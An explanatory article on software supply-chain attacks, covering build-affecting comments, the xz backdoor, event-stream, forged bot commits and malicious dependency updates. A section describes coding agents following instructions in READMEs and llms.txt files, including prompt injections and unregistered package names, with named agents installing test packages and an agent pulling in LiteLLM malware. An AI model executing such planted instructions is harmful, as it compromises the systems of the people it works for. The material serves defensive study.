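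Most compilers discard comments, but some comments affect the program. In Go, a comment such as `//go:build linux` near the top of a file makes the build tool include that file only when building for Linux. If someone changes "linux" to "windows", the Linux version loses everything in the file. The build then usually fails because other code needs the missing parts, but if another file supplies functions with the same names, it can succeed and produce a program that behaves differently. Go also compiles C code written in the comment directly above `import "C"`.

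If a comment in the first two lines of a Python file names a text encoding, Python uses that encoding to decode the rest of the file. PHP programs can read their own documentation comments while they run. For years Doctrine, a widely used PHP database library, let programmers put settings in those comments, such as which database table holds which data.

A syntax-tree comparison that ignores comments would show no difference after the edit to the Go comment. Comparing the Linux programs compiled before and after the edit would reveal the change.

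Some comments affect only the tools that check code. A comment containing `eslint-disable` turns off warnings from ESLint, a checker for JavaScript, and `# type: ignore` does the same for Python type checkers. The program behaves as before, but a reviewer who relies on those warnings no longer gets them.

Documentation can also contain code that runs. This Python function has an example in its docstring:

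```python
def double(n):
    """Return twice the number.

    >>> double(4)
    8
    """
    return 2 * n
```

Python's doctest tool looks for lines that begin with `>>>`, runs them and compares the result with the text underneath. If an example calls a function with 4 and expects 8, changing the 8 to a 9 makes the test fail, and deleting the example as clutter removes a test. Doctest can also run examples in a separate text file. Rust's standard test command runs the examples in a library's documentation comments by default, and one extra line of code makes it run those in the README too.

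Programs that turn documentation into web pages may execute code too. Sphinx, which many Python projects use, runs a Python settings file called `conf.py` every time it builds the pages. This file is usually in the documentation folder and, according to Sphinx's manual, can contain arbitrarily complex code. Sphinx can also load the program itself to describe its functions, which runs any code the program executes on loading. Many projects build their documentation automatically on a server, which may hold the credentials for publishing the site.

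### Documentation as directions for coding agents

Compilers and documentation tools act on text only in the places and formats their manuals describe, so a project can list those places and review them as code. This is much harder with coding agents, because an agent may act on anything it reads.

A coding agent's language model receives the user's request, file contents and command output as text. Developers train models to give the user's request priority, but nothing in the text itself reliably separates instructions from information. When a README gives a command for installing a package, an agent with permission to run commands may run it within seconds, without anyone checking who published the package.

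Some files are meant to direct agents. Many projects keep an `AGENTS.md` or `CLAUDE.md` file that explains how to build the code, which tests to run and what to avoid. Others add skill files, which are instructions that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. These files are usually in Markdown, like most READMEs, so a rule that sorts files by extension would treat them as documentation. Agents can also write these files, so instructions added by one agent may direct the next.

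These instructions can be dangerous even if nobody planted them. In July 2025 a researcher at Aikido, the firm that tracked Glassworm, began searching the npm registry for documentation and settings that named packages nobody had published. The search focused on npx, a command that can download a package and run it in one step. Aikido's *agent skills spreading hallucinated npx commands* reports that when the researcher extended the search to GitHub that December, the name of one nonexistent package, react-codeshift, appeared in more than 200 repositories. The count had passed 237 by the time the researcher registered the name to prevent an attacker from registering it and choosing what those commands would run.

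### Unclaimed packages in llms.txt files

In August 2026, researchers from a group called Pandex reported the same weakness in documentation published by large companies. They looked at llms.txt, a file that a website provides for AI systems. Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* (2026) explains that Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher, proposed the format in September 2024. A standard file has a title, a short summary and lists of links to important pages, each with a note. Software companies often add installation instructions.

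Common Crawl, which archives much of the public web, analyzed 584,107 of these files. A plugin had generated about two thirds of them, so many site owners may never have read their own file closely. A few contained prompt injections, which are instructions written to take control of an AI system that reads them.

TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* reports that the Pandex team checked 6,214 websites belonging to defense contractors, Fortune 500 companies and large technology firms. They found 8,265 files, and 120 of these, each on a different site, pointed to at least one unregistered package or web domain. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers easily trick Fortune-500 companies' AI agents into running arbitrary code* gives 8,565 files, so one figure is probably a misprint. Either way, around 1.4% of the files had the problem.

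Tom's Hardware adds that the files contained 237 such references across six package registries, expired domains and abandoned web hosting addresses. Some were misspelled, and others named packages that had moved or no longer existed. TechRadar also mentions documentation that an AI system had made up.

To test whether anyone followed these references, the team registered some of the free names and published harmless packages that sent a signal when installed. The first signal came after four minutes. Within an hour one had come from a Fortune 500 company, and a few dozen more followed. Very early signals are weak evidence on their own, because security firms run scanners that automatically install new packages. But the researchers named three agents that had installed their packages: Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Nous Research's Hermes. They also found one case where someone had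 already used the trick to distribute real malware.

A company can publish a correct installation command and later let the package or domain it refers to lapse. If a stranger then registers the name, the same command installs the stranger's code. Code review would not catch this attack, because it doesn't require any edit to the documentation.

TechRadar describes two remedies. Companies can clean up their documentation, and agents can stop treating documentation as instructions to execute. It expects the cleanup to come first, and advises organizations to consider the risk before letting an agent run commands. A script can do much of the cleanup by looking up every package and domain named in the documentation. It should run on a schedule, since a name can lapse at any time, and it should check who owns each name. If it checks only whether a package exists, it will pass one that an attacker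 has already claimed.

Scanners can also catch a malicious package after someone registers it. In July 2026 OSV's *MAL-2026-11069* (2026), an entry in a public database of vulnerabilities, flagged an npm package whose name imitated software from Clerk, a login service. The package contained commands that contacted an outside server during installation, but no working code. Pandex's test packages also sent a signal on installation, so this behavior alone doesn't show whether a package came from a researcher or a criminal.

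Many sites need such checks. On November 1, 2026, *Three times as many provider sites serve llms.txt as security.txt* (2026), a survey by the programming interface directory APIs.io, found an llms.txt file on 7,588 of the 26,886 providers' sites that responded, or about 28%. Only a third as many had a security.txt file, which gives the address for reporting a security problem. At least two thirds of the sites with an llms.txt file therefore lacked a security.txt file, and this makes it harder for a stranger who finds a dead reference to warn the owner.

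### Whether a "documentation only" rule is safe

A project that lets documentation changes in without close review would have accepted both PHP commits if it identified such changes by their titles. Checking which files were changed would have stopped them, because the backdoor was in a C source file.

A rule based on files still depends on which files count as documentation. Accepting everything in the documentation folder would let in changes to Sphinx's `conf.py`. Accepting every `.txt` file would include `requirements.txt`, where many Python projects list their dependencies, and `CMakeLists.txt`, which contains build instructions for C and C++ programs. A short list of approved files is safer if it excludes agent instructions and any page with examples that the tests run. Comments in source files should get the same review as code, unless the comment doesn't control a checking tool and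 a comparison shows that the compiled program is unchanged.

A README that no compiler or test reads can still lead a person or an agent to install the wrong package. Projects can limit the damage by having agents ask before installing any unapproved dependency, and by running them in an isolated environment without access to passwords or keys. When a change adds an installation command, the reviewer also needs to look up who publishes the package, since the diff shows only its name.

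## Test files, build scripts and release packages: the xz backdoor

Users don't normally run a project's test files or build scripts. A mistake in either usually causes a failed test or a broken build, which developers notice before users do, so it seems sensible to review product code most carefully. Little published research measures how much less attention reviewers give the other files.

This reasoning is weakest for build scripts, because they determine what the product contains. Suppose a project has a file that checks passwords and a stand-in that accepts any password, so that tests can run without accounts. The build script specifies which file goes into the release. If someone changes it to the stand-in, the release accepts any password, although no product code has changed. Build scripts can also run commands and read any file in the project, including the test files.

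In 2024 an attacker used test files and a build script to put a backdoor into XZ Utils, a set of compression tools found on nearly every Linux system. The attacker was one of the project's two maintainers, who decide what goes into it.

### How Jia Tan became a maintainer

Lasse Collin designed the .xz file format with others between 2005 and 2008, and later maintained XZ Utils alone and unpaid. The programmer Russ Cox reconstructed the attack on the project from mailing lists and the repository in *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024). By his account, someone using the name Jia Tan sent a first patch on October 29, 2021, which added a file that sets formatting conventions for code editors. Other harmless patches followed, and Collin merged the first of them in February 2022.

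That April, a "Jigar Kumar" began complaining on the mailing list that Jia Tan's patches were taking too long, although Collin had already accepted four. In June Kumar wrote that nothing would progress until the project had a new maintainer. Collin replied that long-term mental health issues had limited what he could do, and that xz was "an unpaid hobby project". Two weeks later a "Dennis Ens" suggested that Collin hand part of the project to someone else. By the end of June Collin was describing Jia Tan as practically a co-maintainer. Many of the email addresses used to pressure Collin appear nowhere else on the internet, even in leaked data, so Cox thinks the attacker probably invented these people.

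By the end of 2022 Jia Tan could add commits directly, and next gained the right to make release packages. Cox dates Jia Tan's first release to March 2023, but Collin states in Tukaani's review notes, written after the attack, that he built and signed that package himself. Jia Tan made the packages for the next four versions in the series, 5.4.3 to 5.4.6. Collin checked them afterward and found nothing malicious.

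In *Wolves in the Repository*, Przymus and Durieux (2025) classified every line Jia Tan changed. Most of the work was documentation and translation, which built a steady record of activity without attracting much scrutiny. Jia Tan also reviewed other people's code competently, answered users' questions and maintained the automated tests. Only eight commits were malicious, all in 2024, more than two years after the first patch.

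The attacker would have been hard to spot from this record. Przymus and Durieux concede that an enthusiastic, skilled volunteer would look much the same. The record was also mostly genuine, since Collin marked many commits "OK" in his notes. The good work earned Jia Tan permission to build and sign the packages that other people install, and nobody had to approve what went into them.

### How the backdoor worked

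Developers test a compression library on sample files, including damaged ones that it should reject. The README in xz's test folder had long said that many of these files were made by hand, byte by byte, so there was no better "source code" for them than the files themselves. On February 23, 2024, Jia Tan added several more test files, some of which contained the backdoor in a compressed and disguised form. The hidden code did nothing by itself.

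The script that activated the hidden code was in the release package for version 5.6.0, published the next day. Linux distributions such as Debian and Fedora, which assemble software into a complete system, often build programs from a release archive (a "tarball") instead of the repository. *The xz attack shell script* (Cox, 2024) explains that these archives usually include build files that the repository lacks, because a tool called Autoconf generates them when someone prepares the release. One such file in 5.6.0, `build-to-host.m4`, was an altered copy of a standard build macro, a reusable piece of script. During the build, it extracted the hidden code from the test files and added it to liblzma, xz's compression library.

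The backdoor targeted OpenSSH, which administrators use to log in to servers remotely. OpenSSH doesn't use liblzma itself, but several distributions modify it to work with systemd, the software that starts services on most Linux systems. Systemd's library loaded liblzma. Once loaded into the OpenSSH server, the backdoor replaced a function that checks cryptographic keys. Anyone with the attacker's private key could then run commands on the server without logging in.

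In early March, testers of Red Hat's distributions began seeing errors from Valgrind, a tool that finds memory faults, because of a bug in the backdoor. Jia Tan first committed a supposed fix to the program's C code, which Cox calls a misdirection, then fixed the bug on March 9 by replacing two of the test files. In the commit message, Jia Tan claimed that the original files had been made with random data and that the new ones used a fixed starting value so that they could be reproduced.

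Version 5.6.1 came out the same day. Its hidden script could also read later changes from new test files. Cox notes that adding files would attract less attention than rewriting existing ones.

### How Andres Freund found it

Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the PostgreSQL database, noticed that SSH logins on his Debian systems were using too much processor time, and he had also seen Valgrind errors. He timed a failed login at about 0.3 seconds without the new liblzma and 0.8 seconds with it (Freund, 2024). He traced the delay to liblzma and at first suspected that someone had tampered with Debian's copy, but then found the backdoor in the project's own releases. He alerted Debian and other distributions privately on March 28 and published his findings the next day in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*.

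The backdoor caused the delay by searching the computer's memory for the functions it needed. With a faster search, it might have gone unnoticed for much longer. The project's reviews and tests had not found it in the five weeks since the test files were added.

By then the compromised versions had reached distributions as routine updates, but mostly in editions meant for testing. Debian had them in its unstable and testing branches, and Fedora had them in its development branch and the version 40 beta. Linux Compatible also lists notices from Gentoo, Arch and Kali. Arch and Gentoo didn't connect OpenSSH to systemd the way the attack required, so their login servers were not exposed.

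Przymus and Durieux believe the attacker timed the releases for Red Hat Enterprise Linux 9.4, which many companies run and which came out at the end of April. They know of no case of anyone using the backdoor. Collin published clean versions on May 29, 2024. As of July 2026, nobody had identified the person or group behind Jia Tan (Mastronardi, *Half a Second*, 2026).

### What the commits showed

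The table shows how much review each main step of the attack would have received if xz had sorted its changes by risk, with light review for tests and typo fixes and full review for product code. It draws on the accounts by Collin, Cox, and Przymus and Durieux.

| Change | Declared type and location | What the rule would require | What the repository showed |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023: a way to choose the fastest checksum code at startup | Performance improvement, product code | Full review | Working code, partly rewritten by Collin |
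| February 23, 2024: new test files | Tests | Light review | New binary files that nobody could read as text |
| February 2024: a line telling Git to ignore `build-to-host.m4` | Housekeeping | Probably light review | A correct, ordinary line |
| Late February 2024: a change to the check for Landlock, a security feature | Build configuration | Depends on how the rule treats build files | A stray dot |
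| March 8, 2024: the supposed Valgrind fix | Bug fix, product code | Full review | A plausible response to a real error |
| March 2024: "Fix typos in crc32_fast.c and crc64_fast.c" | Typo fix, product code | Light review by type, full review by location | Edits to two C files |
| March 9, 2024: two test files replaced | Tests | Light review | Different bytes and a false explanation |
| February 24 and March 9, 2024: the altered build macro | None, because nobody committed it | Nothing | Nothing |

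Under the rule, reviewers would have looked only lightly at the test files that held most of the backdoor, though a full review might not have helped much. Git's diff for a binary file normally shows only that the file has changed, and a reviewer who opened one of the test files would have found what looked like damaged compressed data, which matched the README's description.

Another possible clue was probably weaker than it seemed. Freund wrote that no test in version 5.6.0 used the new files, which would have been odd. But Collin, who knows the test suite better, points out in his notes that one of the test scripts automatically picks up every file in the folder.

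Full review might not have stopped the changes to product code either. The June 2023 feature gave the backdoor a way to run early, but it came from another account, "Hans Jansen", and worked as described. It is still unclear whether that contributor was part of the attack. Collin groups the typo commit with the backdoor commits without explaining what it contributed. As with the PHP commits, only a rule based on location would have sent that commit to a reviewer.

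The Landlock change was the only step that a careful reader could have caught from the diff alone. Landlock is a Linux feature that restricts what a program can do, which limits the damage if an attacker takes the program over. To check whether a computer supports Landlock, xz's build compiles a small test program, and it leaves the protection out if the test program doesn't compile. Jia Tan's change put a dot at the start of one line of the test program, so it could never compile and the build always left Landlock out.

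Git lists Collin as the committer of this change, and Cox thinks Collin probably overlooked the dot. Cox places the damage in the configure script, but Collin's notes place it in `CMakeLists.txt`, part of a second build system that xz supports. The purpose of the change is unclear, since Landlock protects the xz command and the SSH backdoor was in the library. A simple test would have exposed the change by building xz on a computer that supports Landlock and failing if the protection was off. According to Przymus and Durieux, Autoconf's developers have since worked on checking the syntax of such test programs, and CMake's developers considered making their version of the check stricter.

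Someone who read only the public repository could not have found the altered macro. Tukaani's *xz backdoor*, Collin's statement on the incident, confirms that the code that triggered the backdoor was never in Git. The line that made Git ignore the macro file was not suspicious, because the standard version of that file appears whenever a developer prepares a build.

Even in his review after the attack, Collin skipped the `.github` folder, which holds a project's automated test settings and which he had never reviewed before. He also didn't list trivial commits, such as typo fixes in comments. These limits were reasonable for one person checking more than a year of commits, but they meant he was sorting changes by location and declared type, much like the rule in the table.

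### Building from the repository

The quickest response was to stop using the release packages. Arch Linux switched to building xz from Git on March 28, 2024, and the operating system Haiku moved to GitHub's automatic snapshots of the repository two days later. Either source would have contained the test files but not the macro, so the backdoor would have stayed inactive.

Some distributions can't easily build every program from its repository. Malka (2025), in *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor*, describes this problem at NixOS, a distribution he helps develop. NixOS usually uses GitHub's snapshots, but it used the release package for xz and so shipped the compromised version. Building xz from the repository requires Autoconf, and NixOS needs xz to build Autoconf. The release package avoids this circular dependency because it already contains the files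 that Autoconf would generate.

Debian's developers disagreed about how much switching to builds from Git would help. In April 2024, Vincent Bernat argued that if Debian had built from Git, the attacker would have put the trigger there too. Another developer replied that more people now build and test from the repository, which might improve the chance of someone noticing. In March 2024, a packager had similarly argued on Debian's mailing list that people expect commits to be small and well explained, and feel comfortable questioning one that looks wrong, even if it comes from the main developer.

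Jia Tan got eight malicious commits past the other maintainer, so making changes public doesn't guarantee that anyone will catch them. But a trigger in Git would have appeared in a diff as readable script and needed a reason for being there. The attacker kept the trigger out of the repository, which suggests that they considered it harder to disguise than the commits.

Debian has made partial progress since then. In *Could the XZ backdoor have been detected* (Optimized by Otto), Debian developer Otto Kekäläinen reports that 93% of Debian's source packages are in Git on its main development site. More packagers are using tag2upload, a newer system that creates uploads from Git. But Debian still cannot enforce that an uploaded package matches the packager's repository, and some important packages, including the Bash command shell, don't use version control for their packaging.

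### Comparing the package with the source

A distribution that needs the release package can compare it with the repository. The packager on Debian's list already did this for every package and had assumed others had tools for it, but found that not everyone made the comparison.

Honest release packages also differ from their repositories. Malka cites Daniel Stenberg, maintainer of the download tool curl, who considers the difference useful because packages can include ready-made manuals and build files. A check that flagged every extra file would therefore produce constant false alarms. In xz's case, it would have listed the malicious macro among many legitimate files. Cox judged the attacker's edits "fairly plausible" even to someone who thought to look, since the attacker had updated the version number and copyright year and added only a few lines that were hard to understand.

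A more specific comparison would have worked better. The macro was supposed to be a copy of a public file from another project, and Freund found that the original lacked the malicious line. A tool could compare each generated or borrowed file in a release package with the official version and report only those that match no known copy. Collin did something similar for the older packages when he regenerated the translation files and confirmed that they were identical. Projects can also ship fewer files that need checking. Partly for this reason, Collin has decided to leave ready-made programming documentation out of future xz packages.

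Open Source Security (2025), a podcast that interviewed Kekäläinen, called the xz backdoor nearly impossible to detect. That is fair for someone reading the repository, but less fair for someone who could compare the release package with the original macro.

### Reproducible builds

A build is reproducible if anyone who uses the same source, tools and instructions gets bit-for-bit identical output. Other people can then rebuild a program and check that the published version came from the published source. Outputs often differ slightly, most commonly because the build writes the current date or a folder name into them.

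Ordinary reproducible builds would not have caught the xz backdoor. Debian's source package for xz contained the altered macro, so anyone who rebuilt it under the same conditions would have got the same backdoored library, and the check would have passed. The method detects tampering that happens after the source package is complete, for example on a hacked build server. Rebuilding can reproduce a compromised build without detecting it, according to an abstract quoted by Reproducible Builds (2026), the project that coordinates work on the method.

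Two variations come closer to detecting a backdoor like the one in xz. One is to make the release package reproducible, so that anyone can regenerate it from the repository and compare. PostgreSQL does this, but Malka expects adoption to be slow because every project has to do the work itself. The other, which Malka proposes, is to build the program once from the release package and once from the repository, then compare the results. This avoids most of the false alarms, because extra manuals or build files shouldn't matter unless they affect the finished program.

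The second method has a weakness in this case. Freund found that the hidden script acted only during builds of Debian-style or Red Hat-style packages. NixOS uses neither format, so its two builds might well have matched. Such a comparison is most useful when each distribution runs it with its own normal build process.

Adoption of ordinary reproducible builds is now high in some places. Levsen (2026), in *reproduce.debian.net*, reported these results for Debian packages on standard Intel and AMD processors in May 2026:

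| Debian branch | Packages reproduced |
|---|---|
| forky, the next release | 97.2% |
| trixie, released in 2025 | 95.6% |
| Security updates for trixie | 82.7% |

That month, Gevers (2026) announced in *bits from the release team* that Debian "must ship reproducible packages". Debian's software now blocks new packages from entering the testing branch if they can't be reproduced, and existing packages if they are no longer reproducible. Gevers said in a follow-up message that maintainers can request exceptions. Older packages that were never reproducible can stay for now.

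A study summarized by Reproducible Builds found that up to 93% of packages in the Nix collection, which NixOS uses, were reproducible in 2024. The share of reproducible apps in the Android repository IzzyOnDroid reached two thirds in June 2026. Reproducible Builds reported in April that openSUSE's build service had added a way to verify reproducibility.

These figures measure how many packages can be verified, but users benefit only if someone independent verifies them. Levsen counted five or six services that rebuild Debian's packages and appealed for more, asking his audience whether they really wanted to put all their trust in him. A tool demonstrated in June 2026 lets a Debian computer refuse any package unless two independent rebuilders have confirmed it. Comparing release packages with their repositories would have mattered most for xz, and there are no similar figures for that check.

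### When the hidden part is in the source

If Jia Tan had committed the trigger to Git, the repository and the release package would have matched, and every rebuild would have produced the same result. Levsen makes the general point in his slides that insecure software remains insecure when built reproducibly. Only defenses that examine the source or limit what the code can do would then remain.

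A project can ask contributors of binary test files for the program that generates them. A reviewer can read that program, run it and check that it produces the same file. Collin has kept some of Jia Tan's harmless test code in xz in case someone later adds proper files "along with a generator program". In the commit message of March 9, Jia Tan claimed that the two replacement files could be reproduced from a fixed starting value. If anyone had asked for the generator and that value, the claim would have been easy to check. This won't work for files made by hand, but a project can keep those few and small.

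A project can also build its product from a copy of the source without the test folder, and add the tests afterward. The xz macro would then have found nothing to extract. An attacker could still hide code in a different folder, but the build would enforce the assumption that tests can't affect the product.

Removing unnecessary dependencies can block an attack even when nobody has found the hidden code. On March 5, 2024, more than three weeks before Freund's disclosure, systemd's developers merged a change that stopped their library from loading liblzma at startup. They made it as part of a general effort to slim down the library. Once distributions had adopted the change, OpenSSH would no longer have loaded liblzma, and the attack would have failed. Cox mentions speculation that the attacker knew the change was coming and rushed the release to get ahead of it.

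## Dependency updates

A dependency update changes which version of outside code a project uses. JavaScript projects usually list their dependencies in `package.json`. An entry can accept a range of versions, so a fresh installation may pick up a newer one. It can also name an exact version, which is called a version pin. For code that comes directly from a Git repository, the strictest pin is a commit hash, an identifier that Git computes from the commit's contents.

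Dependencies have dependencies of their own, so a project that names ten packages may install hundreds. A lockfile records the full set. Castopod's *plugins-lock.json*, a manual page for podcast-hosting software, describes a typical lockfile, which holds the exact version of each plugin, the address it came from and a checksum of the downloaded file. Lockfiles are tedious to review because tools write them and people aren't supposed to edit them by hand.

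Many projects use an update bot, a program that watches for new versions of dependencies and opens a pull request for each one. Two common ones are Renovate and GitHub's Dependabot.

### One changed line and the code behind it

Suppose a bot proposes this change:

```diff
-    "axios": "1.14.0"
+    "axios": "1.14.1"
```

The description "update axios to 1.14.1" is accurate, and the change is a single line in one file. Neither shows what the update does, because the code that changes belongs to another project and isn't in the diff. A reviewer also can't insist that behavior stay the same, as with a formatting change, because people update dependencies to get bug fixes and new features.

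Version 1.14.1 of axios, a JavaScript library for making web requests, was malicious, but reading its source code would not have revealed this. According to Datadog Security Labs, the source was identical to that of 1.14.0, and the only meaningful change was a new line in axios's `package.json` that added a dependency called plain-crypto-js. The malware came with that package. A project could therefore receive the malware through two one-line changes, its own update to the axios version and the dependency added in axios.

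### How much of an update anyone has reviewed

Teams that accept updates without reading them rely on someone in the other project to have read them. Imtiaz and Williams (2022), in *Are your dependencies code reviewed?*, measured how often this happens. They took the latest ten updates of the 1,000 most downloaded packages in each of npm, PyPI (Python), Crates.io (Rust) and RubyGems (Ruby). Their tool traced the changed lines in each published package to the commits that introduced them, then checked GitHub for signs that a second person had been involved. It could analyze 24,944 updates from 3,214 packages, about 74% of the updates selected.

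| Registry | Median share of changes reviewed | Updates fully reviewed | Updates with no review |
|---|---|---|---|
| npm | 5.9% | 1.2% | 48.9% |
| RubyGems | 31.0% | 5.1% | 31.3% |
| Crates.io | 42.9% | 14.5% | 32.9% |
| PyPI | 52.7% | 24.3% | 30.0% |
| All four | 27.2% | 11.0% | 36.5% |

The median update changed 51 lines, so many updates are short enough to read. But each update went from one version to the next, and a project that skips several versions gets all their changes at once.

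The researchers counted a change as reviewed if one person wrote it and another merged it, whether or not the second person read it, so the figures may be too high. On the other hand, the npm figures may be too low, because many npm packages contain JavaScript that a tool generated from other source files, and the researchers couldn't trace those generated files. For npm updates with no untraceable files, the median was still only 6.1%. The data are from 2021, and habits may have changed since.

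Imtiaz and Williams observed that maintainers tend to review outsiders' contributions but often leave their own unreviewed. An attacker who becomes a maintainer or takes over a maintainer's account therefore gets the least scrutiny.

They also found that 20.1% of updates contained at least one file that was missing from the public repository. For npm and PyPI, the share was about a third. Most of these files had ordinary explanations, such as compiled code. In 24.1% of npm updates, individual changed lines matched no commit, and nearly all of these updates had such lines in `package.json`. The axios attacker's new line was also in that file, so an alarm for unexplained changes there would also flag a great many harmless ones.

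### event-stream

In 2018 an attacker reached the users of a bitcoin wallet by adding a dependency to event-stream, a JavaScript package. *A Systematic Analysis of the Event-Stream Incident*, by Arvanitis, Ntousakis and colleagues, reports that the package averaged about two million downloads a week. According to CNCF's *The event-stream vulnerability*, a contributor called "right9ctrl" made useful contributions until the original author handed over the package. Jia Tan later used a similar approach with xz.

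npm's *Details about the event-stream incident* reports that on September 9 the new maintainer added a dependency called flatmap-stream in version 3.3.6. The flatmap-stream files on GitHub looked innocent, but the published package was different. It contained encrypted code in a file that passed for test data, and this code took effect only in the build of one application, the Copay wallet. There it altered the app so that it would steal the keys of accounts holding more than 100 bitcoin or 1,000 Bitcoin Cash. Copay first stated that no public release contained the code, then confirmed that versions 5.0.2 to 5.1.0 did.

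The code was disguised within the package itself. The maintainer's account was genuine, and the new version visibly added a dependency. Because the target was narrow, almost nobody who installed the package would notice anything wrong.

According to the security company Snyk, discovery took two and a half months. After a strange deprecation warning in another developer tool raised questions, a user named Ayrton Sparling reported the odd-looking dependency on November 20. On November 26 npm removed flatmap-stream and version 3.3.6 of event-stream, and took over the event-stream package to prevent further abuse. Arvanitis and colleagues date the public announcement to October 5, which conflicts with the other two accounts.

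### Commits under a bot's name

In July 2023, attackers used Dependabot's name to disguise changes that had nothing to do with dependencies. *Surprise*, by Checkmarx, a company that sells code-scanning tools, describes hundreds of public and private repositories with commits that appeared to come from "dependabot[bot]". The attackers had stolen the owners' GitHub access tokens, which let a program act for a user without a second login step. GitHub (2023) also reported that attackers had used the bot's name to make users trust a commit.

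The attackers disguised the commit only by naming Dependabot as its author. The commit message was "fix", whereas Dependabot's messages normally name the package and the old and new versions. The diff added an automated job that sent the project's stored secrets to an outside server and, in every JavaScript file, a line that loaded a password stealer. Anyone who opened the diff would have seen that it wasn't a version update. Checkmarx thinks the attackers were counting on developers not to look, because many don't check what Dependabot changes.

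GitHub can make a forged author name look more official because it uses the author details in a commit to link to a user's profile (Holtgrave, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025). The attackers began on July 8, and Checkmarx noticed on July 24. Most victims could not have checked for themselves whether someone else was using their token, because GitHub showed token activity only to enterprise customers.

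In the March 2025 attack on tj-actions, the attacker imitated both a bot and its usual work. The project's best-known product, changed-files, is a GitHub Action, a ready-made step that projects add to their automated builds. It lists the files that a commit or pull request changes, and more than 23,000 repositories used it. The attacker added a commit that made changed-files print a build's passwords and keys to the log, which anyone can read if the project is public.

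Esler (2025), in *tj-action/changed-files GitHub action was compromised*, reports that the commit was titled "chore(deps): lock file maintenance" and dated 16:57 UTC on March 14. The attacker made the Renovate bot appear to be its author. The "chore(deps)" label and the author name were both false, but they could mislead only someone looking at the action's own repository.

Projects that used the action received the malicious code through its version tags. A Git tag such as `v35` is a label for a commit, and anyone with write access can normally move it. The attacker moved all 361 tags to the malicious commit. A project that referenced `v35` then ran the attacker's code in its next build, with no pull request, no diff and no new version number.

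It is unclear whether the imitation also fooled an automatic merge. *GitHub Actions Supply Chain Attack*, by Palo Alto Networks' research team Unit 42, states that the attacker slipped the commit into a pull request from the real Renovate, which the project then merged automatically. A commenter who identified themselves as Renovate's author disagreed in an online discussion, *Tj-actions/changed-files GitHub Action Compromised*. They wrote that the commit was not on any branch and that the false name just made it less conspicuous, though they were writing partly from memory because the repository was offline. Either way, the attacker already had write access, and moving the tags was enough to spread the code.

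The commenter added that the real bot signs its commits and GitHub marked this one "Unverified", but that few people look at the mark. Sharma (2025), in *Harden-Runner detection*, reports that StepSecurity's monitoring tool detected the attack when a build contacted an unexpected internet address. A copy of GitHub's advisory at Ecosyste.ms dates the exposure to March 14 and 15. Unit 42 traced the stolen access used in the attack back through two other projects to November 2024, and found that the attacker had first targeted the cryptocurrency company Coinbase.

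### Real bots and malicious packages in 2026

By 2026, attackers could rely on real update bots to distribute malicious code. On March 31, an attacker used a hijacked maintainer's account to publish two malicious versions of axios: 1.14.1 and, 39 minutes later, a release for users of the older 0.x series. Trend Micro reports that the attacker had published plain-crypto-js about 18 hours earlier to avoid alarms triggered by brand-new packages. After it ran, the malware replaced its own files with a clean decoy.

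GitGuardian's *Supply chain attacks every other morning* reports that Dependabot upgraded the first public repository to the malicious version within five minutes of its publication. At least 895 public repositories adopted that version, and 527 of them were still available when GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked passwords and keys, did its analysis. In that group, 214 of the updates came through pull requests, 154 of them from bots. Projects merged 95 of the bots' pull requests, 50 of them through another bot with no person involved. One of these projects, a code generator called JHipster, automatically merged Dependabot's updates unless they moved to a new major version, and it merged the malicious one 56 minutes after publication.

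The pull requests in the axios case came from the real bot and made the updates their titles described. The deception was entirely in the package, so checking the author or the declared type of change would not have revealed a problem. The malicious versions were available for about three hours, from 00:21 to 03:15 UTC, according to the training institute SANS.

Update bots helped spread other attacks that spring. When trivy-action, which runs a security scanner in automated builds, was compromised, bots updated some projects to the malicious version, which then ran in the builds meant to test the update. In April, GitGuardian confirmed that in one case Dependabot had pulled a tampered copy of another scanner into a build with access to secrets. That scanner was made by Checkmarx, the company that had exposed the fake Dependabot commits.

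Coding agents can also install malware by updating dependencies. When attackers compromised LiteLLM, a Python library for working with language models, an agent at one company decided to update the lockfile of a small experiment that used the library. The update downloaded and ran the malware. The company wasn't monitoring the project, and someone discovered the infection only because the computer was unusually busy. Nothing in GitGuardian's account suggests that the agent meant harm.

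In June, attackers used a Red Hat employee's GitHub account to compromise at least 32 of the company's npm packages, according to Unit 42. The largest wave came in August with ChainDrop, a worm that searched each infected computer for npm credentials and used them to publish malicious versions of that developer's packages. It also added itself to the settings of coding tools, including Claude Code and GitHub Copilot, to stay on the machine.

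A Russian news report, *Новый червь ChainDrop поразил более 400 NPM-пакетов* (2026), counted 2,212 malicious releases of 444 packages, while TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages* puts the number of packages above 1,300 and credits Aikido with uncovering the worm. In *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs*, Muncaster (2026) puts the affected packages' combined installs at two billion a month. Three related packages, keyv, flat-cache and file-entry-cache, together had about 450 million weekly downloads, so they probably account for most of that total.

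A study by the data company Databricks suggests that most of the danger comes from hijacked trusted packages. EconoTimes' *Compromised npm packages account for most exposure in study* reports that the researchers examined about 5,400 malicious npm packages published between December 2025 and October 2026. Only 7% were compromised legitimate packages, but these accounted for more than 99% of recorded downloads. Most of the compromises used a legitimate account and left the ownership records unchanged. The download figures are monthly snapshots, so they show how widely people used a package, not how many installed the malicious version.

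### Waiting before an update

The simplest defense is to wait a few days before adopting a new version. Dependabot, Renovate and package managers such as npm all have a setting for this, and GitGuardian recommends three to five days. With a three-day wait, Renovate would not have proposed axios 1.14.1 until April 3, but npm removed it on March 31. Publishing plain-crypto-js 18 hours in advance would not have helped the attacker get past this wait.

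Waiting to install an update works if someone else finds the problem in time. The identity company Okta observes that malicious updates to popular packages tend to be discovered quickly. Malicious code that is in less popular packages or narrowly targeted can go undetected for much longer. *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads* (Arghire, 2026) describes eight malicious packages that attackers had published since August 2023. A three-day wait would not have stopped the event-stream attack either. In the tj-actions attack, a wait counted from a version's original release date would have been useless, because the attacker changed versions released years earlier.

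Waiting to update also creates a free-rider problem, because if everyone waited, fewer people would run the new code and notice something odd. Automatic scanners can reduce this problem by inspecting a package as soon as it appears, but they don't eliminate it. For example, StepSecurity's tool caught the tj-actions attack because builds were already running the malicious code.

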